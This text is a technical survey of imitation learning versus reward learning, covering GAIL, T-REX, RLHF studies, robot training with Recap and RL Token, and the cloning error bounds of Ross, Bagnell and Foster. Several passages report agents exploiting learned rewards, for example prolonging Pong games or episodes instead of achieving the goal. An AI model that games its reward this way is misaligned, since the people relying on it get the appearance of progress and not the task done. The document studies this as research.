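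Some methods that practice still do poorly when the demonstrations are thinned. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) tested this on four walking and running tasks by keeping only every tenth pair. The average score of the paper's own adversarial method fell only from 99.1 to 96.3, but IQ-Learn, the IRL algorithm behind one of the leading Minecraft agents of 2021, averaged 19.5 with the thinned data.

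Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, also found that plain cloning does excellently on the benchmarks used for GAIL, but they identify a class of harder problems in which a simulator should help. Suppose the policy cannot copy the demonstrator exactly, errs on a fraction ε of the demonstrator's states over T steps, and visits some states up to C times as often as the demonstrator did. The guarantee for cloning then allows a total error of order CTε. Using a simulator to find which states the policy visits, and correcting for the difference from the demonstrator's states, can reduce this to order Tε without new demonstrations. If the policy reaches states that the demonstrator never visited, C is infinite and the correction no longer works.

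### Half a million trained agents

*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) tested how much adversarial imitation depends on tuning by training more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks while varying over 50 design choices. Each agent learned from eleven thinned demonstrations. On HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker and Ant, adversarial imitation did very well even without special measures to stabilize the discriminator. GAIL's success on these tasks therefore did not depend on one research team's settings. The main results compare adversarial methods with one another, so they don't show how large the advantage over well-tuned cloning would be.

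The experiments also exposed a flaw in GAIL's reward. Because −log D is always positive, a policy can get more reward by making the attempt last longer. In Hopper, Walker, Ant and Humanoid, an attempt ends early if the robot falls. On tasks of this kind, Orsini and colleagues found that GAIL's form of reward did much better than the alternatives, but its advantage disappeared once they corrected for the length of attempts. Much of the learning had come from the extra reward for staying upright. This can't explain all of GAIL's results, because GAIL also beat cloning on HalfCheetah, where attempts have a fixed length.

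Orsini and colleagues found that the reward formula that worked best with demonstrations from RL-trained programs was not the best one for human demonstrations. They had human data for two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated hand. People pause to think, move at varying speeds and sometimes stop before the door is fully open, and a discriminator can learn to detect these quirks instead of skill. Two tasks are too few for a general rule, but they give reason to doubt that GAIL's margins over cloning would be the same with human demonstrations, since those margins were measured with program-made ones.

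### From demonstrations to rewards in language models

Language models can practice without a simulator, which removes one obstacle to this approach. Three recent methods use this practice to learn more than SFT does from the same demonstrations.

Fanconi and colleagues call their method R-AIRL. It trains a critic to score reasoning token by token, then trains the language model on the scores. A critic trained only to separate expert text from the model's own could rely on style, so they count the model's solutions as good examples when the final answer matches the demonstration's. The bad examples are model solutions with other answers and expert solutions with inserted errors. They tested versions that score every token, every 15th token or only the last. The datasets were GSM8K (school arithmetic), MMLU-Pro (difficult multiple-choice questions from many subjects) and MedReason (medical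 exam questions). The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with a margin of error of about 2 points.

| Dataset | Model | SFT | R-AIRL, best version | RL with an answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 91.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 50.6 | 53.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 48.4 |
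| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 57.1 |
| MedReason | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.6 | 69.2 |
| MedReason | Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 82.8 |
| MedReason | Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 69.3 | 71.8 |

R-AIRL beat SFT in seven of the nine settings, and the version that scores only the last token beat SFT in the same seven. But only the three gains on GSM8K clearly exceed the margin of error. SFT did better with Llama3.1-8B on both of the other datasets. On AIME 2024, a much harder mathematics contest, SFT and R-AIRL tied at about 3.4 percent.

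R-AIRL's gains also depend heavily on answer matching. A smaller model scored 56 percent on GSM8K with matching and 31 percent without it. Matching acts as an answer checker, so R-AIRL is closer to RL with a programmed reward than its description as learning only from demonstrations suggests.

RARO, which Cai and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Escaping the Verifier*, doesn't use answer matching. A critic sees an expert's answer next to the model's and has to identify the expert's. RL trains the critic to choose correctly and the model to write answers that make the critic fail. RARO beat the baselines that had no answer checker, including SFT, on all three tasks: Countdown (a number puzzle), advanced mathematics and poetry. The poetry result supports the advocates' case most strongly, because a poem has no final answer to match.

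Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, take the reward from the SFT model itself. They prove that SFT on text is a special case of IQ-Learn, so a model's log-probabilities already contain a reward:

log π(aₜ | sₜ) = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Here V(s) measures how much reward lies ahead from state s. Summed over a reply, the V terms cancel except for the one at the prompt, which is the same for every reply. Ranking replies by their total log-probability is then the same as ranking them by total reward. In practice this would favor short replies, because every token's log-probability is zero or negative. Their method, Dense-Path REINFORCE, therefore subtracts the log-probability under a copy of the model saved halfway through SFT:

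reward = log π_SFT(a | s) − log π_half(a | s)

A token whose probability rose from 0.2 to 0.4 during the second half of SFT gets a reward of log 2, about 0.7. RL then pushes the model further in the direction SFT was already moving it.

Li and Vu's team used the same 100,000 demonstrations for SFT and for the reward, with four pretrained models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. On three sets of general instructions, GPT-4o preferred the new model's replies to the SFT model's 55 to 67 percent of the time, counting ties as half. Without the halfway copy, however, the method lost to SFT in 11 of 12 comparisons. When the method gave the whole reward at the end of a reply, Mistral-7B lost to SFT on all three sets.

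This reward contains no human judgments beyond the demonstrations, so the improvement is good evidence that SFT had not fully used the demonstrations. The true size of the improvement is less certain, because language models wrote the demonstrations and another language model judged the results. Part of the gain may be a closer match to a style that such judges rate highly.

### The price of practice

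GAIL needed few demonstrations but many steps of practice. On most of the walking tasks, Ho and Ermon used 25 million simulated steps, and on Humanoid 75 million, about as many as RL had needed with the true score. A physical robot making ten decisions a second would take 29 days of nonstop running to complete 25 million. Ho and Ermon expected that starting from a cloned policy would make learning much faster, but Orsini and colleagues later found that it helped very little, because the untrained discriminator quickly spoiled the cloned policy.

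One alternative is to learn the simulator as well. *DITTO* (DeMoss, Duckworth and colleagues, 2023) trained a network to predict what happens next in five Atari games and let the policy practice inside it, with a reward for staying close to the expert's path. The policy matched or beat the expert in all five games without playing the real games during training. But the predictor needed 1,000 recorded episodes per game, even when the policy had only four expert episodes to imitate. In two of the games, most of the methods tested matched the expert with those four episodes.

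RL also adds instability. An adversarial variant in the same study collapsed twice on Ms. Pac-Man. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K fell to 38.4 percent when R-AIRL scored every token, far below the 70.1 percent it reached with SFT. In some runs, Fanconi and colleagues also saw the learned reward keep rising while accuracy did not.

Advocates accept that a learned reward may be wrong in ways that appear only once a policy optimizes it. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes helps to prevent this, but people then have to keep judging for as long as training continues.

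## How good the demonstrator is

Behavioral cloning reaches its lowest loss by reproducing the demonstrators' behaviors in the proportions in which they occur. Suppose that 60 percent of the demonstrations of a task score 1.0 and the other 40 percent score 0.2. A faithful clone then averages

0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68

which is the demonstrators' own average. A learner that also has the scores can give up the weaker behavior and average 1.0. If it can practice, it may find something better than any of the demonstrations.

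### How a clone can beat its demonstrators

An imitator can score higher than its demonstrators' average. Language models and similar policies have a temperature setting τ, which raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to 1. At τ = 0.1, a 60–40 split becomes about 98–2, and the average score in the example rises from 0.68 to 0.99. *Transcendence* (2024) proves that sampling at low temperature amounts to a majority vote among the demonstrators, and tests this on chess. A model trained only on games by players up to a certain rating surpassed the best of those players, but only at low temperature. The vote works because different players make different mistakes, so the sound move gets the most votes.

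The same vote makes a bad habit worse when most of the demonstrations share it. If 60 percent of the demonstrations showed the weaker behavior, a clone that matched those proportions would average 0.52, and sampling from it at τ = 0.1 would lower the average to 0.21.

Developers can also filter out the bad demonstrations or condition on quality. To condition on quality, they train on all the demonstrations, with a quality label added to the policy's input, and set the label to "good" at run time. Allshire and colleagues used operators' names as the label in their T-shirt experiment. Both approaches require someone to know which demonstrations are good. Imitation then has some of the same information as reward learning, and the remaining question is whether imitation or reward learning uses it better.

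### Extrapolating from ranked demonstrations

If every demonstration is poor, filtering and conditioning can at best reproduce the least poor. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, tried to do better with a ranking of the demonstrations from worst to best. Their method, T-REX, fits a network r(s) that scores each state, so that higher-ranked attempts get a higher total:

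P(attempt B ranks above attempt A) = σ( Σ r(s) over B − Σ r(s) over A )

This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with a sum over states in place of a single score. A network that has learned what separates a bad game of Breakout from a mediocre one, such as the number of bricks destroyed, may also correctly score a game far better than any it has seen. RL then searches for such a game.

Brown and colleagues took demonstrations for eight Atari games from RL agents saved at different points in training, with 12 attempts per game. They ranked the attempts by true score and hid the score display from the reward network. For most games they trained the network on 6,000 pairs of short clips. The clip from the better attempt never started earlier in the game than the clip from the worse one, which biased the network toward rewarding progress. They then trained an agent on the learned reward for 50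 million frames.

| Game | Best demonstration | Average demonstration | T-REX | Cloning from video | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 686 | 3,336 | 568 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 14.5 | 221 | 13 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 40 | 587 | 8 | 0.3 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 6,742 | 0 | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −15.6 | −2 | −21 | −21 |
| Q∗bert | 800 | 627 | 32,346 | 150 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 373 | 747 | 0 | 0 |
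| Space Invaders | 600 | 333 | 1,033 | 88 | 370 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled its score in four. These scores come from the best of three training runs, so a typical run would score lower. The comparison also puts cloning at a disadvantage, because that baseline had to infer the demonstrator's actions from the video. GAIL failed even though it received the actions and better demonstrations.

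Two of the successes are weak evidence that the reward captured the goal of the game. In Pong, the learned reward favored long games, and the agent learned to prolong them without winning. In Q∗bert, the learned reward correlated poorly with the true score, but the agent happened to find a repeatable trick that appears in none of the demonstrations, luring an enemy off the edge. On a simulated four-legged robot, T-REX covered a distance of 7.3, while the best demonstration covered 54.6.

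Brown and colleagues also used recordings of novice human players in five games. T-REX clearly beat the best novice in Q∗bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, but did worse in Montezuma's Revenge (0 against 2,600) and Ms. Pac-Man (551 against 1,360). These two games, like Hero, involve navigating a maze while balancing several objectives. A reward fitted to a dozen attempts apparently misses too much of what matters in such games.

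The rankings do not have to be perfect. Ranking 12 attempts takes at most 66 comparisons, and Brown and colleagues asked crowd workers to make them for the original eight games. The workers' majority choices agreed with the true order for 59 to 88 percent of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five games. Enduro had the least accurate rankings, and the score there fell from 587 to 0.03.

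### Why mixed quality alone did not favor RL

T-REX's agents had unlimited practice, but knowing the scores helps much less when a robot has only a fixed set of recordings to learn from. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested this in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, using a benchmark called robomimic. Two experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced operators each recorded 50 demonstrations per task on simulated robot arms. A separate dataset has 200 demonstrations per task from one experienced operator. For the two easiest tasks, Mandlekar and colleagues also collected attempts by an RL agent at various stages of its training.

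BC-RNN in the table is behavior cloning with a recurrent network, which gives the policy a memory of earlier observations. BCQ and CQL are offline RL algorithms. They use the recorded rewards to estimate each action's return and favor actions with high estimates. The rewards here simply mark task completion. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Task and source of data | BC | BC-RNN | BCQ | CQL |
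|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube, RL agent | 65.3 | 70.7 | 91.3 | 64.0 |
| Move a can, RL agent | 64.7 | 68.7 | 75.3 | 1.3 |
| Move a can, six operators | 86.0 | 100.0 | 62.7 | 22.0 |
| Fit a nut on a rod, one operator | 78.7 | 84.0 | 50.0 | 5.3 |
| Fit a nut on a rod, six operators | 52.7 | 78.0 | 14.0 | 0.7 |
| Pass a hammer between two arms, six operators | 11.3 | 65.3 | 2.6 | 0.0 |

BCQ did best on the RL agent's mixed attempts, as we would expect from the argument about the demonstrator's average. But it did much worse than BC-RNN on the human data, which also varied in quality. Part of BC-RNN's lead comes from its memory, since people act on what happened earlier as well as on what they see now. However, plain cloning, which like BCQ has no memory, still beat BCQ on nearly all the human datasets.

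The reward was probably part of the problem. The weaker operators mainly took longer to finish, and a reward for completion does little to distinguish a slow success from a quick one. To test the algorithms with a clearer signal, Mandlekar and colleagues had one operator record two attempts from each of 100 starting positions, one successful and one in which the can landed outside the bin. On this dataset, BCQ succeeded 44.7 percent of the time, CQL 6 percent, plain cloning 64 percent and BC-RNN 70 percent. Training BC-RNN on only the successes could probably have beaten all four results, because it reached 99.3 percent with 100 demonstrations of the same task by the two experienced operators.

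A clear score was not enough either, because the algorithm also has to work out which actions led to it, and human recordings may offer too few alternatives to compare. The RL agent had tried many different actions during training, so its data gave BCQ more to compare.

Weak demonstrations can improve a cloned policy. On the nut task, adding 100 demonstrations by inexperienced operators to 100 by experienced ones raised BC-RNN's success rate from 66.0 to 73.3 percent, but lowered plain cloning's from 58.7 to 46.7 percent. BC-RNN has memory, so it may infer from the first few movements which kind of operator it is imitating, though the experiment did not test this.

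All these figures are for the best version of each policy saved during training, which Mandlekar and colleagues could identify only by running every saved version in the simulator. The offline RL results are also from 2021. Researchers still use the six-operator recordings to test newer algorithms, including *RoMAN-Flow* (2026).

### Early results with language models

Two OpenAI studies did much to establish RLHF as the standard way to train assistants. The first, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), trained models to summarize Reddit posts. The demonstrators were Reddit users who had added short summaries to their own posts. The team first trained models on these summaries with SFT, then collected about 65,000 human comparisons, fitted a reward model to them and used it as the reward for RL.

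People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter RL model to the users' own 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for an SFT model ten times as large. Ratings on a seven-point scale show more directly how the demonstrators' quality limited SFT. With 6.7 billion parameters, the SFT model earned the top rating for 20 percent of its summaries, close to the users' 23 percent, while the RL model earned it for 45 percent. All the models ran at temperature zero, so favoring the most likely words was not enough to make SFT better than its demonstrators.

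Length explains about a third of the gap between the 6.7-billion-parameter models, because the RL model had learned to write longer summaries. Unequal human effort is a bigger problem. Labelers spent thousands of hours comparing summaries, and Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that they could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations. The study therefore shows only that a model trained with a learned reward can outperform casual demonstrators.

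The demonstrators in the second study were more careful. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test. The contractors wrote replies to about 13,000 prompts for SFT and ranked model outputs for another 33,000. Each ranking covered four to nine replies, giving 6 to 36 comparisons. The resulting 175-billion-parameter model, InstructGPT, beat the SFT model of the same size in 73.4 percent of comparisons. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, so the model had not merely adapted to its trainers' tastes. But InstructGPT was also trained on more human data than the SFT model.

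The advantage persisted in a later experiment that used 10,000 prompts each for demonstrations and comparisons. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (2024) reports how often people preferred each model's replies to those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. SFT won 44.3 percent of the time, and SFT followed by RL won 55.1 percent. GPT-4 won 69.8 percent, so a model that copied GPT-4 well would have beaten both.

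The comparison has changed since 2022 because developers can now take demonstrations from a stronger model, often one already trained with RL, as Hou and colleagues did. Such a model's average demonstration is much better than a Reddit user's or a contractor's, so InstructGPT's 73 percent is a poor guide to how much RL would add today. The developer of the strongest model doesn't have this option.

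### Robots that learn from their own attempts

In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence combined demonstrations with human judgments to train physical robots to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble cardboard boxes. The paper is named after their vision-language-action model. Its training method, Recap, begins with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations of many tasks, then demonstrations of the target task. The robot then attempts the task, and a person labels each attempt a success or a failure. During some attempts, an expert watches and takes over the controls to correct mistakes.

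The labels determine the reward. Each time step costs 1 point, a successful finish costs nothing further, and a failure brings a large penalty. A second network, the value function V, learns to predict the total reward from any moment to the end of the attempt. In a successful attempt, this is minus the number of steps remaining. The advantage of an action compares what happened over the next N steps with what V had predicted:

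A = (reward over the next N steps) + V(after) − V(before)

Suppose V is −400 when the robot reaches for a shirt and −320 fifty steps later. The advantage is −50 − 320 + 400 = 30, so the movement saved 30 steps compared with the prediction. If a clumsy grasp had left V at −420, the advantage would be −70. A single label at the end of an attempt can therefore be used to judge every action in it. Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025), an article on the company's website, gives the example of a robot that struggles to insert an espresso machine's filter holder because it picked the holder up at the wrong angle.

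Recap uses these judgments to condition on quality. During training, the policy's input includes the words "Advantage: positive" if the advantage exceeds a threshold and "Advantage: negative" if it does not. The expert's corrections always count as positive. The policy learns from all the data, good and bad, by supervised learning, and at run time the robot always gets the positive label. By Bayes' rule, this amounts to

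π(a | s, positive) ∝ π(a | s) · P(positive | s, a)

In the example at the start of this section, suppose the value function marks the better behavior as positive 90 percent of the time and the weaker behavior 10 percent of the time. The share of the better behavior then rises from 60 to 93 percent, and the average score rises from 0.68 to 0.94. The last step of Recap is therefore still a form of imitation, in which the learned value function selects which parts of the data to imitate.

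Amin and colleagues measured both success rate and throughput, which is the number of successes per hour. Throughput depends on both reliability and speed. A robot that takes three minutes per attempt and succeeds 80 percent of the time completes 16 tasks an hour. Halving its failures raises this only to 18. To double its throughput to 32, the robot also has to cut the time per attempt to about 1.7 minutes. The table compares the model after training on the robot's own attempts with the same model after demonstrations alone.

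| Task | Success | Throughput |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | Near its maximum from the start | Up by half over two rounds |
| Varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | Failures roughly halved, final rate below 90% | More than doubled |
| Espresso | Failures roughly halved, final rate above 90% | More than doubled |
| Cardboard boxes | About 90% for folding and for labeling | Fell in the first round, doubled after the second |

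With T-shirts and shorts, the gain was almost entirely in speed, because the reward penalizes every step, whereas a clone learns to move at the operators' pace. With the boxes, gains in speed and success rate are hard to separate, because most failures came from running out of time.

The version trained only on demonstrations lacked the robot's attempts, the outcome labels and the corrections, so the main comparison cannot show which of them mattered most. Two smaller experiments leave out the corrections. One produced the T-shirt results, using 300 unaided attempts per round. In the other, the robot had to fold one particular shirt with its collar facing up, from a starting position where the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, it succeeded 97 percent of the time. Outcome labels were enough here to remove a mistake that the demonstrations had left.

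The choice of algorithm mattered too. Amin and colleagues also trained policies with PPO and advantage-weighted regression, using the same T-shirt data and value function. Advantage-weighted regression copies the best actions and largely ignores the rest, much like filtering. Both methods reached reasonable results, but they had far lower throughput than Recap and had difficulty improving on the policy trained with demonstrations.

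None of these experiments used the same hours to collect more demonstrations instead, though more demonstrations can also help a great deal. In a laundry-folding project with the company Weave, Physical Intelligence added Weave's data to the pretraining of π0.6, the version of the model trained by imitation. Human interventions per load fell by 50 percent, and repeated missed grasps fell by 42 percent.

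### Tasks that need precision

Operators who control a robot remotely find it hard to demonstrate movements that need sub-millimeter accuracy, so their recordings are slow and inconsistent. Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, worked on four tasks of this kind: driving a small screw, threading a zip tie, and plugging in an Ethernet cable and a charger. They fine-tuned π0.6 on one to ten hours of demonstrations per task and then froze it. A small added network compressed its internal state into a single vector, the RL token. Two further small networks learned from this vector while the robot practiced. One, the critic, estimates the return Q of a movement, and the other, the actor, adjusts the movement ã that π0.6 proposes. The actor minimizes

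−Q(s, a) + β ‖a − ã‖²

so it departs from the proposal only when the critic expects a large enough gain. The only reward was a person's verdict of success or failure. The actor controlled only the hardest 5 to 20 seconds of each task, and training used between 15 minutes and 5 hours of robot data.

π0.6 was already reliable with the Ethernet cable and the charger, and RL made the hardest phase of those tasks about three times as fast. With the screw and the zip tie, RL mainly raised the success rate, which went from 20 to 65 percent for the screw. Success was lower when the robot performed a whole task, because mistakes in grasping and lifting carried over, but RL still improved on the base policy.

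For the Ethernet task, Xu and colleagues also trained π0.6 with DAgger on the corrections people made during practice. The resulting policy succeeded about as often as the RL policy but gained much less speed. Half of the RL policy's insertions were faster than every human demonstration. The cloned policy tends to approach the port, back off and try again, while the RL policy pushes the connector in and, if it catches, keeps up the pressure and wiggles it. No demonstration contains this movement, so filtering or labeling the demonstrations could not have produced it.

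Practice with a reward did not guarantee such gains. Two other RL methods, which choose one small action at a time, failed to learn the Ethernet task. Removing the penalty for departing from π0.6's proposals hurt performance more than any other change Xu and colleagues tested. The RL policy was faster than the operators, but it still needed their demonstrations to keep its search close to movements that worked.

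## How long the task is and whether mistakes can be undone

The damage that a cloned policy's mistakes do depends on how many decisions a task takes and on what each mistake costs. Suppose a task has 100 steps worth one point each, and the policy has a 1 percent chance of a mistake at every step. If a mistake costs only its own step, the policy loses 1 point on average. If a mistake forfeits that step and all later ones, the policy earns the point for step t only if it has made no mistake so far, which has probability 0.99ᵗ. Its expected score is

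0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63

so it loses about 37 points. Length also matters more when mistakes are final. A 10-step version of the task loses 0.1 points if each mistake costs one step and about 0.5 if mistakes are final. Making the task ten times longer therefore multiplies the loss by 10 in the forgiving case and by about 70 in the unforgiving one.

### The classic bound

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proved that cloning's worst-case loss grows with the square of the horizon, T. For a simple derivation, assume that the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state and that each of the T steps is worth between 0 and 1. Let εₜ be the probability that the policy disagrees with the demonstrator at step t, measured in the states the demonstrator visits, and let ε be its average over all steps.

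1. Until its first mistake, the policy has taken the same actions as the demonstrator, so it is in a state the demonstrator would also have reached. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most εₜ.
2. After that mistake, the policy may be in states that the training data never covered. In the worst case it earns nothing from then on, which costs at most T points.
3. Multiplying the probability by the cost and adding over all steps gives

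J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ Σ εₜ · T = T²ε

where π_E is the demonstrator's policy, as before. For 100 steps and a 1 percent error rate the bound is 100 points, which is the whole reward and much more than the 37 points actually lost. But the quadratic growth is real. Ross and Bagnell constructed a problem in which the loss does grow in proportion to T²ε, so no general bound based only on ε can grow more slowly.

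Errors can accumulate quickly even when they can be undone. In Kääriäinen's 2006 sequence-prediction problem, each prediction builds on the previous one, so an error makes all later predictions wrong until another error cancels it. With 100 steps and a 1 percent error rate, the formula gives about 29 wrong predictions.

### Correcting the policy's own mistakes

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) replaces the worst case in the second step with a measure of recoverability. This measure, u, is the most that one wrong action can lower the total reward if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. In parallel parking, u is small for turning the wheel slightly too late, because a good driver can straighten the car out, but large for scraping another car.

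To derive the new bound, imagine that the policy controls the first t steps and the demonstrator controls the rest. Moving the handover one step later changes who chooses a single action. This makes a difference only if the two disagree there, and it then costs at most u. Moving the handover from the start of the task to the end takes T such changes, so

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ uTε′

where ε′ is the policy's error rate in the states that the policy itself reaches. With u = 1 and ε′ = 0.01, a 100-step task loses at most 1 point. If u is as large as T, the bound is quadratic again.

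Cloning trains only on the demonstrator's states, so a low ε does not guarantee a low ε′. A cloned policy recovers from mistakes only if the task allows recovery and the policy has learned how to recover. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's DAgger method teaches recovery by retraining the policy, after each round of corrections, on all the data collected so far. In early rounds, the demonstrator can also keep control part of the time, so that the policy spends less time in states that a better policy would never visit.

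After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one trained policy is guaranteed to lose no more than uTε_N plus a constant, where ε_N is the error rate of the best single policy on all the states collected. The guarantee is weak if no available policy can handle all those states.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on the racing game Super Tux Kart, using a track that floats in space. A person steered, and the policy learned to map the colors in a shrunken screen image to a steering angle. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. Plain cloning did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly identical and included few examples of steering back to the middle of the track. After 15 rounds, the DAgger policy never fell off the track.

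In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that could see the game's internal state. It always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its demonstrations never showed the cloned policy what to do when it was right against one, and the policy often got stuck there. More demonstrations did not help. DAgger was trained on the correct actions for the situations it encountered, including these, and traveled about 3,000 units per stage out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300.

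DAgger helped much less with reading handwritten words, identifying 85.5 percent of letters correctly compared with 83.6 percent for cloning. An early error did little damage because its only effect was to give the policy a wrong previous letter as one of its inputs, and the policy could still see the image of each letter.

### Why longer tasks need not require more demonstrations

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the quadratic bound is too pessimistic for an important class of problems. The bound had been a standard argument against cloning on long tasks for more than a decade.

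The argument combines two results. Suppose training has n demonstrations and chooses among N candidate policies, one of which is the demonstrator's. The error rate per step is then at most of order log N / n, where log N reflects how much data it takes to single out the right candidate. An error rate of ε in turn costs at most about RTε, where R is the largest possible total reward. Together these give a loss of order

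R · T · log N / n

If each step is worth up to one point, then R = T and the loss grows with T². Each result is the best possible for some problem, but under these assumptions no single problem can be the worst case for both.

Foster and colleagues avoid the extra factor of T by counting faulty attempts instead of faulty steps. Let ρ be the probability that the policy disagrees with the demonstrator at least once in an attempt. An attempt without a disagreement earns the same reward as the demonstrator's, and an attempt with one loses at most R, so

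J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ Rρ

The value of ρ is the same whether the demonstrator or the policy is in control, because their attempts are identical until the first disagreement. Therefore, moving from the demonstrator's states to the policy's own adds nothing to the bound, even though this move caused the trouble in the classic argument.

The log loss fits naturally with this way of counting. Summed over a demonstration, it equals minus the log of the probability that the policy would choose all of the demonstrated actions. Minimizing it therefore fits the distribution of whole attempts, and Foster and colleagues prove that ρ is then at most of order log N / n, however long the attempts are. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss satisfies

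J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ 8R · log(2N/δ) / n

With a million candidate policies, about 1,400 demonstrations are enough to bring the loss below a tenth of R with 95 percent confidence. This number is the same whether an attempt takes 100 steps or 10,000.

In the 100-step example, a 1 percent error rate per step gives a 63 percent chance of at least one mistake, and if mistakes are final, the policy loses 37 percent of the reward. With the same error rate, it would lose 90 percent on a 1,000-step task. To keep the chance of at least one mistake at 63 percent over 1,000 steps, the error rate per step has to fall to 0.1 percent, and the loss is then 37 percent again. Longer demonstrations can lower the error rate in this way because they contain more examples, and a policy that uses the same parameters at every step can learn from all of them.

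The table gives the order of the loss for a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same state. N₁ is the number of candidates for a single step.

| Reward | Same parameters at every step | Separate parameters for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse (total at most R, whatever the length) | R · log N / n | T · R · log N₁ / n |
| Dense (up to 1 point per step, so R = T) | T · log N / n | T² · log N₁ / n |

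Nearly all current systems, including the transformers behind language models, belong in the middle column. In that column, when rewards are dense, the total reward lost still grows with T, but the fraction lost does not.

Foster and colleagues also prove that in this setting no imitation method can do better than order T/n for every problem with dense rewards, even if it can query the demonstrator during training and every mistake loses only one point. DAgger therefore has no general advantage over cloning on long tasks when the policy shares its parameters across steps. It can still have an advantage when each step has separate parameters, because the number of points lost to a single mistake then replaces R in the bound.

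### What the new result leaves standing

The classic inequality still holds. A policy with a fixed error rate per step and no way to undo its mistakes loses more reward on longer tasks. But Foster and colleagues show that this does not mean cloning must need far more demonstrations as tasks get longer. Their result depends on assumptions that may fail in practice.

One assumption is that the candidate policies include the demonstrator's. If even the best candidate differs from the demonstrator on a fraction ε₀ of steps, the loss can again be of order RTε₀, and more data will not remove it. This probably happened in Super Tux Kart, because a weighted sum of pixel colors is too simple to reproduce a person's steering. A large neural network is much less limited, but it may still lack information that the demonstrator had, such as the internal game state available to the Mario planner.

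The demonstrator must also be consistent. If the demonstrator's actions vary at random, as most people's do, the loss shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. The number of demonstrations needed to keep it below a fixed number of points can then grow with T², even for methods that can question the demonstrator. If no single action changes the expected return by more than a constant amount, the number grows only with T, so recoverability matters again when the demonstrator is variable.

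Foster and colleagues also give examples in which querying the demonstrator during training reduces the data needed by almost any amount. In one, the demonstrator's first action follows a complicated random pattern, but any bad first action is easy to correct with the second. Cloning has to learn the pattern, while DAgger only has to learn the correction. In another, the demonstrator also reports how much reward each possible action would bring. This feedback helps enormously in states the policy has reached itself, but not at all when added to a fixed set of demonstrations. These examples are artificial, but they show that evaluations can be more useful than actions, and that the advantage may depend on collecting them on-policy.

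### Walking, shooting and closing brackets

Foster and colleagues tested their prediction by training neural networks to imitate demonstrator networks of the same design, so that the candidate policies always included the demonstrator's. They scaled the rewards so that the demonstrator's total reward averaged 1 at every task length.

With the number of demonstrations held fixed, lengthening attempts from 50 to 500 steps left the loss about the same in Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, and slightly reduced it in BeamRider, an Atari shooting game. BeamRider's loss may have fallen because longer attempts provide more examples.

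The language task was to complete a string of nested brackets of three kinds, closing each one in the right order. The loss grew with the number of symbols to be added, although the transformer used the same parameters at every step. Longer strings require the network to track more open brackets, and the demonstrator's weights grew with length, which suggests that the policy itself became harder to learn. A simple driving game showed a weaker form of the same pattern.

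These results support the theory, but the conditions were favorable. In Walker2d and BeamRider, the demonstrators were networks that Foster and colleagues made fully consistent, and the task did not change as it got longer. Outside the laboratory, longer tasks usually involve new kinds of decisions, so they may be more like the bracket task.

### When actions are continuous

Counting disagreements works for tokens and button presses, which a policy can match exactly. It works poorly for steering angles, because a policy that is off by a thousandth of a degree counts as disagreeing with the demonstrator. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives the example of a smooth curve learned from n points. The average error can be as small as 1/n, yet the chance of an exact match at a new point is zero. In the notation above, ρ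 is then 1, so the new bound does not rule out the policy losing everything.

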